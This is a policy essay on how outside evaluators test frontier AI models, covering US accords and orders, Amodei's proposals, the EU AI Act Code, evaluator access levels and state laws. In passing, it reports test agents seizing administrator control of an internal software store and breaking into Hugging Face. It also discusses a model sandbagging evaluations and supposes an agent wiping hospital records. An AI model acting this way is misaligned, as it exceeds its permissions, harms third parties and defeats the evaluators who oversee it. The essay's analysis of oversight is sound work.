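Tests of one model are also a poor guide to what the next can do. Many safety frameworks assume that a weaker "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one and give the company time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the dangerous ability might instead appear before the next test, or at the same time as the precursor. The jump in Irregular's results between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly abilities can grow.

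### Making the developer argue for safety

One reply to the critics is to keep the tests but require the developer to use them in a "safety case", a structured argument that its system is safe, with evidence for each step. Outsiders then look for gaps in the argument, and a gap counts against release even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes between producing facts about a model and judging the evidence as a whole, which seem to require very different skills. It predicts that companies will report most of the relevant facts themselves and that third parties will produce only a small share. On this view, a firm that tests a company's security doesn't also need to judge whether the overall argument holds.

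METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic does not have to resolve METR's objections before releasing a model. When METR found the argument about automated research inadequate, Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and it remained on sale. If Anthropic had carried the burden of proof, it would have had to fix the argument before launch.

Safety cases are also subject to the limits of testing, since many assume that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests can't use it to cause harm. If regulators demanded certainty, no frontier model could pass. The critics would welcome that, but a government that wanted some models released would have to decide how much doubt to accept. It could ask the developer to estimate how often its tests miss an ability, and to show that its safeguards would limit the damage if the tests missed one. A developer that can do neither has a weak case,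 regardless of its model's test results.

### Evidence without a veto

The other reply is that evaluators can be useful without deciding any release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety. Despite their doubts, Barnett and Thiergart also think that test results can give people in policy debates a shared set of facts and build support for safety requirements.

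The Belfer data partly support this reply. The researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 trackable findings, almost one in five, which is a respectable share for technical reports. It may also be an underestimate, because officials can act on a briefing without citing it. But only one of the 40 cases involved binding action. In the others, a government may have taken the finding seriously, but no company had to change anything as a result.

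Evidence can also reassure people too much. A legislator who hears that outside experts tested a model and found no serious danger may reasonably see less need for a law, even if the experts had only four days and expected to miss some problems. Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating, as prominently as the result, how likely their tests were to find a problem.

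## The White House accord and proposals for review before release

Governments rarely take binding action on evaluators' findings, and the US government's main agreement on outside evaluation is not binding. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed that outside auditors should check their safety controls, but they hire the auditors themselves, and the accord doesn't require them to wait for an audit before releasing a model.

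### What the six companies signed

The accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
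2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The external auditor would need access to records and employees to judge whether the controls work, but the company decides how much access to give. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

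The accord describes what companies "should" do. It has no penalty for noncompliance, no enforcement body and no requirement to publish the auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Consumer protection law might apply to a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned, but probably not to one that openly dropped the pledge.

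The accord also does not define a qualified auditor, independence or a conflict of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but OpenAI's programme already illustrates the problem. OpenAI could count either Goodfire or Apollo Research as its external auditor without breaking the accord, even though Goodfire's work is close to consulting and Apollo considers its own pilot too limited to be a credible evaluation.

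The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, so the audited companies will help write the standards that auditors apply. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to make the measures law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

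### Deadlines for hiring but not for finishing

The accord had no dates at first. In early October, Trump announced a task force to follow up on his meeting with the companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

On December 3, the White House published the deadlines that the six companies had agreed with the task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

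There is no deadline for completing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, before it has minimum standards to audit against, and its board committee could review compliance a month later without a completed audit. Even an audit at AAL-1, the least demanding of the four proposed assurance levels, takes weeks to a few months, so a thorough auditor who started in January would probably have little to give the committee by the end of the month.

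Outsiders can still check whether the companies meet the deadlines. In January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, explain who set the scope and say when the results are due. Anthropic could point to METR or Accenture, and OpenAI to its four assessors, but a company can work with an evaluator without appointing it to audit the company's controls. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, is similarly loose. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines.

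### Executive Order 14409 and the government's own testers

The federal government also tests models itself through CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Under such agreements, government staff can test a model and suggest improvements, but the company may release the model without making them.

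Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, gives the larger role to intelligence and defence officials. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises the order's goals as promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, explains that national security agencies build a classified benchmark for hacking ability. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks for access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers can choose not to take part.

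An earlier draft set the window at 90 days. PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing that version after objections from the industry, including Sacks. According to Fortune (2026), Trump said America was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

Thirty days is still long by current standards. SecureBio had 22 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's release, and Irregular usually has two or three days. The order's bigger limitation is that a benchmark for hacking ability can't show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or resist its developer's control.

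The Federation of American Scientists makes two main criticisms of the order. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who get the most advanced models before everyone else.

The worry about mistakes is realistic, since even Irregular's specialists mostly failed to predict which hacking challenges models would find hard. Irregular published that failure, so others can learn from it. If the NSA misjudged difficulty in the same way, its threshold could miss a dangerous model, and the result might reassure the developer. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks itself, so it is expert in what attackers need but has an interest in access to models that are good at hacking.

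The federation would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors to provide a second opinion. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They also already have secure facilities and technical staff. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The federation would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners.

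These centres would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one branch of the department would be checking another through a contractor that depends on the department for its funding. This arrangement would probably catch technical errors, but it would do less to reassure a company that suspected officials of treating it unfairly.

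### Blocking a model by directive

The executive order is voluntary, but Trump's June directive barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to take both models offline.

A restriction based on nationality resembles export control, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. Such a restriction makes sense if the worry is that foreign governments or companies will exploit a model, but it is poorly suited to most of the dangers that evaluators test for. American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign criminals can, and a model that attacks other computers on its own may do so whatever its user's nationality.

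Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The White House denies that it approves private companies' releases. If officials do hold models back without saying why, developers can't know which test results would satisfy them, and the public can't tell how much, if at all, an evaluator's evidence influenced the decision.

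Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and Anthropic competes with companies whose leaders are on better terms with the president. Without published criteria, an official with a sound reason to delay an Anthropic model would have trouble proving that the delay was justified.

### Senator Warner's AI Safety Board bill

Senator Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill, which has not become law, would have made early access a legal duty. Companies would have had to provide access to a model 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days or, in some cases, 72 hours.

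OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on November 17. A 45-day review would take up more than half of that interval. The review need not delay a release by the full 45 days, because the company could run its own tests at the same time, but the model would have to be nearly finished much earlier.

Changes to a model during the review are harder to handle. SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to replace an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks before launch. Restarting a 45-day review after every such change would give companies a reason to avoid late repairs, but if changes never restarted it, customers might get a different version from the one reviewers approved. A sensible rule would require a short retest of whatever the company had changed, and a full review only if the model's abilities had grown.

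The value of a reporting deadline depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days after the alert that led its staff to the evidence, which is within a 72-hour deadline. But on July 5 its staff had found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. If that had counted as an incident, a report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents attacked Hugging Face, and someone outside the company might have asked why the tests were still running.

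A deadline doesn't help if the company fails to notice the incident. Anthropic went three months without noticing the break-ins that occurred during its tests. An embedded evaluator with access to the test records could have checked them sooner.

### Amodei's case for mandatory testing

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic used to ask for much less. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected serious dangers but didn't know what form they would take, and it feared that detailed rules would create paperwork while missing the real risks. So it supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough to regulate directly, and his main example is Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities.

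Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and protect it against political favouritism.

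By November, Amodei (2026) had proposed five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself without people, and control over the industry's overall pace. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would assess the risk each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or the organisations they license would run mandatory tests, and every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access". The government's power to block models would extend beyond commercial releases to internal training and use.

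The Hugging Face attack over the summer supports the extension to internal use. One of the models involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that covered only releases would not have applied to it, however strict its tests.

The June essay limited the blocking power to its four named risks, but the November proposal adds "other key national security risks". That wording could cover a danger nobody has thought of yet, but it could also give officials an excuse to block a model for political reasons. Amodei proposes to guard against this with a well-defined administrative process. How well it worked would depend on details such as whether officials had to publish their reasons and whether a company could appeal.

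| Design | Who tests or audits | When | Can a company decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires | No date for finishing | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | National security agencies, for hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Yes |
| Warner's bill | Reviewers with early access | From 45 days before release | No |
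| Amodei, June 2026 | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | Before release | No |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed evaluators, with others embedded in the company | Before release and during internal training and use | No |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these proposals. It already pays for much of this testing, so a legal requirement would cost its less careful rivals more. That doesn't make the argument wrong. Amodei's main point, in a passage that Stanton quotes, is that even if most companies operate safely, a single one that doesn't could endanger the public. This risk is hard to address with voluntary measures.

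### Who should do the checking

Three approaches compete for support. Companies could keep commissioning audits voluntarily, a government agency could test models itself, or the government could give private evaluators legal authority to test them.

Voluntary auditing can start and adapt faster than auditing required by law. The six companies had about three months from signing a one-page accord to hire auditors, while Congress may take years to pass a law. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard as soon as a new kind of test appears. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

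A mandatory review could be much slower than its supporters expect. The FAA can take five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. Amodei himself complains in the June essay that drug regulators typically take seven or eight years to approve a treatment, and predicts that the number of drugs designed with AI will overwhelm them. An agency reviewing AI models could be overwhelmed in the same way. Supporters of private evaluators can reasonably reply that several licensed firms could work in parallel. A fixed deadline would also help if the law specified what happened when reviewers missed it. If the company could then release the model without approval, it would benefit from stalling, but an indefinite delay would punish it for the agency's lack of staff.

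The rivalry with China makes any delay more damaging. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on UK AISI's cyber tests, so a wait of several weeks could use up a noticeable part of the leading companies' advantage. Amodei would protect the American lead by other means, including tighter controls on chip exports and better security for model weights. If those measures worked, the United States could review models for longer with less risk to its lead.

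No approach has a clear lead in expertise. Government testers have classified information, while private evaluators already do most of the outside work on biology and loss of control. The companies' own staff know their models best, and OpenAI's staff found hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra that Irregular's tests had not shown.

Anyone proposing to delegate legal authority to private evaluators also has to explain where enough of them will come from. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, but rapid growth makes quality harder to maintain when so few people can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed. OpenAI specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it specified the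 measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessor institutions the framework depends on. If Congress adopted the override provisions first, companies could escape state rules before anyone was ready to enforce the federal ones.

Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, threatens all three approaches. A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and Gujarat's experience suggests that licensing alone won't prevent this. The FAA let Boeing employees do some certification work on its behalf. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators criticised those employees' conflicts of interest and the FAA's oversight. Licensed evaluators would be less prone to capture if they were assigned centrally and their work was re-checked, as in Gujarat's reforms.

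A government tester doesn't depend on AI companies for business, but politicians can put pressure on it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. The June directive gives this argument some support because it shows how quickly a president can intervene. An independent body could resist pressure better if its members had fixed terms and its funding didn't depend on either the White House or the companies, though it would still need some legal power to make companies cooperate.

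The remaining disagreement is about who has the right to decide. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, provided they publish their criteria and let courts review their decisions, because a company that releases a dangerous model imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it. Defenders of voluntary audit can argue that a government still shouldn't control which general-purpose information tools its citizens may use, especially through secret tests. Private evaluators, however expert, have no comparable claim to decide. They are better placed to supply the evidence, while a public authority makes the decision and explains it.

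Congress would have to create that authority, and Trump could veto it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Stanton quotes two academics who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any regulation and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override it is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may be willing to cooperate on safety.

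## European and US state laws that call for outside evaluators

Congress has not yet created an authority that could judge frontier models, but the European Union has one. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that these are currently models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. It adds that the Act is vague about how companies should assess the risks. A voluntary code supplies the details, including a role for outside evaluators. American states have mostly required companies only to disclose whether they use such evaluators, though California will soon start approving some evaluators itself.

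### How an outside test becomes part of the EU process

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a company to test its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company's own staff can do the testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds the expectation that outsiders will test the model too. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show this some other way. When the Code came out, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

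The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the steps for a company that has signed:

1. The company identifies the model's systemic risks. It always has to consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.
2. Its staff test the model for each risk, using methods at least as good as those of the people who might misuse it.
3. Qualified independent external evaluators test it as well, unless an exemption applies.
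4. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests. If they aren't, it can't release the model until it has reduced them.
5. It writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report justifies the decision and describes how the external evaluators' input affected it.

The company still decides whether to release the model, so an evaluator who finds something alarming can't block the release. But the company has to explain itself to a regulator, which none of the voluntary American arrangements require.

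### Qualified, but how independent?

To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. It must also agree to protect any confidential material it sees. The Code suggests a PhD, having developed a widely used test, or three years' relevant work as evidence of expertise.

The provision on external evaluators has no comparable test of independence. It doesn't cover who pays the evaluator, who chooses it or what else it sells. Accenture could plausibly qualify to test Anthropic's models while earning money from installing them for other businesses.

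The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum evaluation time for most risks and methods. SecureBio's access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release was relatively long, but it lasted only about 16 business days.

Evaluators get further rights after a release. The company has to give an adequate number of them free access to the model, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. It can delay publication for at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger. These terms are much better for evaluators than the OpenAI contracts that bar them from publishing without the company's written approval.

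### The two exemptions

A company can skip external testing for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have been through the full assessment with acceptable results. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think it dangerous.

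The new model then has to meet three conditions. It must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the danger. The company must know of no other difference that would make the new model materially riskier.

These conditions should disqualify most new flagship models from the exemption. After Irregular's results, for example, OpenAI could hardly have called GPT-6 Astra similarly safe to GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattacks. Because general ability counts too, a model that is much more capable overall can't claim the exemption for biology just because its biology scores stayed flat.

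A series of small updates is harder to police. A company might compare each model only with the one before, and after several updates end up with a considerably more capable model that no outsider has tested. The ban on material increases in risk should prevent this, but the company itself judges whether it has complied. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or carry out the tests it skipped, and it may have released a newer flagship by then.

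The other exemption covers a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so such an exemption is hard to avoid for now. But the company judges who is qualified, and could set security requirements that no small evaluator can meet. The Code doesn't specify how much more cautious the company must be if it uses the exemption.

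interface, a European technology policy think tank, argued that the AI Office should run an accreditation scheme for evaluators. That would close much of this gap, since a company would have trouble explaining why none of the accredited evaluators was good enough. interface also wanted the Office and EU governments to help pay for new evaluators through grants and competitions.

### What the AI Office can do to a company

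Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can require a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers took effect under the Act on August 2, 2026. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this grace period doesn't cover recent flagships such as GPT-6.2 Astra. A company sends the Office its report but doesn't need approval before a release. The Office can intervene if it finds a problem.

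That depends on the Office having people who can find one. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended increasing its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They praised UK AISI for recruiting technical staff quickly and paying them unusually well, and warned that the EU would lose such people to places like UK AISI unless it did the same. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. If the computing threshold stays at 10^25 operations, the chapter may soon cover hundreds of models, and the Office would have far fewer specialists for each one.

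The Commission's power to appoint experts could help with expertise and independence. A company can't replace an evaluator working for the Commission with a more lenient one. SecureBio's contract to develop biological threat evaluations for the AI Office is a step in this direction.

### What "appropriate" access means

Under the Code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access to the model and its details. The Code ties "appropriate" to three standards: "best practice", which companies already accept; "the state of the art", which goes further; and "more innovative" methods beyond that. None of these standards specifies whether an evaluator can retrain the model or see its training data.

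*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) translates the three standards into access levels, which describe what an evaluator can see and do. The AI Assurance Levels instead grade how much readers can trust an audit.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
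|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, reasoning traces, checkpoints, a helpful-only version | System prompt, safeguards, dangerous topics in the training data | Best practice | A minor update or low-risk model |
| AL2 | All of that, plus retraining on the evaluator's data and the probabilities behind each answer | Detailed account of the company's own tests | State of the art | A significant jump in ability |
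| AL3 | All of that, plus a full view of the model's inner workings | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More innovative | A release that depends on the result |

One proposal would give evaluators at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. It interprets the Code as making AL1 the minimum, which many evaluations have not reached. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

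The probabilities at AL2 are useful because some dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a model would write a particular line of attack code once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who tries 1,000 times will miss it about 90 percent of the time, since

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

An evaluator who can see how likely the model is to choose each word can measure the small chance directly.

Suppose an evaluator with AL1 access wants to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network. She gives a helpful-only version 50 attempts at a simulated network, and it succeeds twice (these numbers are invented). The model may be bad at hacking, she may have given it poor tools, or it may be underperforming on purpose. She can read its reasoning for clues, but she can't retrain it to see whether it improves. If she concludes that it poses little risk, she may have missed an ability it has, which is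 called a false negative.

With AL3 access, she retrains the model on solved practice attacks, and it now succeeds 30 times out of 50. This creates the opposite danger, a false positive, because the retraining may have taught the model a new ability instead of uncovering one it was hiding. To find out, she can give the same training to an older model that she knows is weak. If the older model improves about as much, the training probably taught both models the skill.

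She also has to consider who could do the same thing. A thief with the model's weights could retrain it, but an ordinary customer may not be able to. If the weights are well protected, her result is better evidence of the harm a theft could cause than of the danger from customers.

Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both kinds of error, because evaluators can rerun tests and compare their results with the company's. That seems right for evaluators who have time for checks like the one on the older model. In a two-day test, they might get a dramatic number and have no chance to find out what it means.

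The paper acknowledges that the three levels will also change over time. Best practice depends on what companies already do, so when one company gives evaluators more access, the AI Office may come to expect it of the others. But if every company gives evaluators very little access, the standard stays low and none of them is breaking the Code. In January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3's full view of a closed model's inner workings. OpenAI has since brought in Goodfire to study what happens inside its models during training.

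### Letting evaluators in without letting secrets out

Companies often cite security as a reason to limit access. This concern is reasonable because, for instance, someone who can see a model's probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to make the security argument more precise in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists.

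They list seven ways in which access can go wrong:

- someone steals the model;
- someone learns enough from its answers to build a copy of its abilities;
- someone tampers with it;
- a way around its safeguards gets out;
- an evaluator exposes material by accident;
- an intruder gets hold of an evaluator's login or key;
- an evaluator's access continues after the work has ended.

They estimate how severe each risk would be with six types of access, from asking questions to working on the company's computers. They then match risks with protections and assign each protection to the company, the evaluator or both. An evaluator can use this to respond to a refusal. If a company won't share training data because someone might steal the model, the evaluator can point out that reading a list of data sources doesn't expose the weights, and ask which risk the company has in mind.

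METR's two security incidents fit the list well. An expiry date or spending limit on the stolen key would have reduced the loss, but protecting its keys better would not have prevented the accidental exposure of METR's test data.

Google supported the RUSI project, and AI companies took part in the workshops, so both had an interest in how severe the risks appeared. Evaluators also took part, which probably balanced this somewhat. The severity ratings are expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The ratings would be a good starting point for deciding what an evaluator has to fix, but a poor basis for rejecting one automatically.

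### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose to what extent third-party evaluators were involved.

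A company could therefore comply by stating truthfully that it used no outside evaluators. The disclosure is still useful because journalists and customers can compare companies, and the law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a frontier company, though a lawsuit over a false safety claim would also be embarrassing.

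New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach after amendments. It requires companies to report serious incidents faster, within 72 hours, but not to commission an outside assessment. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that this omission ignores what other industries learned from failures such as Enron, where employees were under pressure to avoid findings that would be costly to act on. A disclosure rule does little about that pressure, because staff who avoid a bad finding have nothing to disclose.

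| Law | What it means for outside evaluation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Companies that sign the Code have outsiders test new models, with two exemptions | Commission able to enforce the Act since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Companies disclose how they use outside evaluators | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Companies make similar disclosures | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 |
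| California SB 813 | The state approves expert verifiers, and companies choose whether to hire them | Signed; approval criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors have to register before checking compliance with state law | Signed; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| Illinois | Large developers commission outside audits | Requirement starts in 2028 |

### California's approved verifiers

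Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

Under California's SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AI companies don't have to hire an IVO to develop or release a model in the state (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Governor Newsom may want to go further. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require embedded evaluators at the leading companies and whether to set standards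 for an adequate audit.

SB 813 is clearer than the EU Code about independence. The agency must consider whether a verifier depends on the company for its operations or management, and whether it can reach conclusions free of the company's control. The verifier can charge the company a market rate, but its fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier over conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

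The law gives the agency much less information about whether a verifier is too lenient. A verifier proposes its own tests and metrics in its application. Its annual reports summarise its methods and describe relevant changes to its funding and governance, but they don't have to state how many clients it passed or what it found. If one verifier approved every model it saw while another often raised objections, the agency might not learn this from their reports.

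The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft in which a state commission would publish minimum standards for complying with the law and more demanding ones for advanced safety. Common standards might have made it less useful for a company to shop around for a lenient verifier, because it would have faced roughly the same test everywhere. In the final law, the agency sets criteria for verifiers and convenes working groups to help identify standards, but it doesn't have to decide how safe a model should be.

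### Competing to be strict or competing to be easy

Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model and initiated SB 813, thinks competition can work. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that government set the safety outcomes, licensed private experts check whether models meet them, and companies take part in return for public trust and legal clarity. Private firms can then update their tests faster than a government can rewrite its rules. Connecticut has authorised a similar voluntary pilot, and Virginia has ordered a study. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have CAISI license such verifiers.

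The Center for Democracy and Technology is less confident, warning that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk and the harms that most affect people. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that tests often don't reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about the main risks and how they would arise. A lenient verifier can then defend its choices as a reasonable difference of opinion, and a regulator would have trouble proving otherwise.

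Fathom's proposals meet part of this objection. Fathom wants verifiers to test models directly instead of checking paperwork, and thinks participation should be compulsory where the harm could be catastrophic. It also accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory. This matters because a company that needs approval has the strongest reason to look for a lenient verifier.

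I think a regulator that licenses verifiers should therefore re-check their work and assign them centrally, as Gujarat did, at least for catastrophic risks. It should also publish how often each verifier approves a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could make their income independent of the company's goodwill. But evaluators would then depend heavily on that body, so they would need a way to appeal if they lost their accreditation unfairly.

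### Should approval protect a company in court?

The March 2025 version of SB 813 offered civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a state-designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later draft replaced this with a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law has neither protection, and under it an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

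Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's records, an injured patient sues the developer, and a private verifier had certified the model. If certification gave the developer immunity, the lawsuit would probably fail. If it meant the developer was presumed to have taken reasonable care, the patient would have to produce evidence of carelessness, most of which the company would hold. Under the final law, the developer can tell the court about the audit, but the patient's lawyer can show that the verifier spent only three days on it and never tested the agent on a live system.

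The case for stronger protection is that companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. An audit costs money, and any problems it finds could later help someone sue. If the audit offers little in return, a cautious lawyer may advise against it. The companies that volunteer may then be those with the fewest problems to hide.

But legal protection makes a lenient verifier much more valuable to a company, which would be buying a defence against lawsuits as well as a good reputation. Immunity would also remove the threat of a lawsuit, one of the few pressures on a company to fix dangers that its verifier missed.

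A legislature that wanted to offer more legal protection than California does could limit it to the risks the verifier tested and the model version it examined. The law could also remove the protection if the company withheld information or later changed the model significantly. A thorough audit would then protect a company more in court than a narrow one, which would give companies a reason to choose a demanding verifier. Courts would need to distinguish thorough audits from narrow ones, and until verifiers have a record of catching real problems, California's weaker wording seems safer.

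## Insurers as a source of demand for evaluation

Insurers may have to pay part of the cost when someone successfully sues an AI company, so they have their own reason to learn how dangerous a model is, even where no law requires an evaluation. They have begun to act on this when insuring businesses that use AI agents, but much less when insuring the companies that build frontier models.

### Why an insurer wants to know the risk

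Insurers need to judge how risky a client is, because they lose money on claims if they charge a risky client too little and lose a safe client to a competitor if they charge too much. An evaluation can help them judge that risk. An insurer may require one before it offers cover, set the price according to the result, or refuse to insure a client that does badly.

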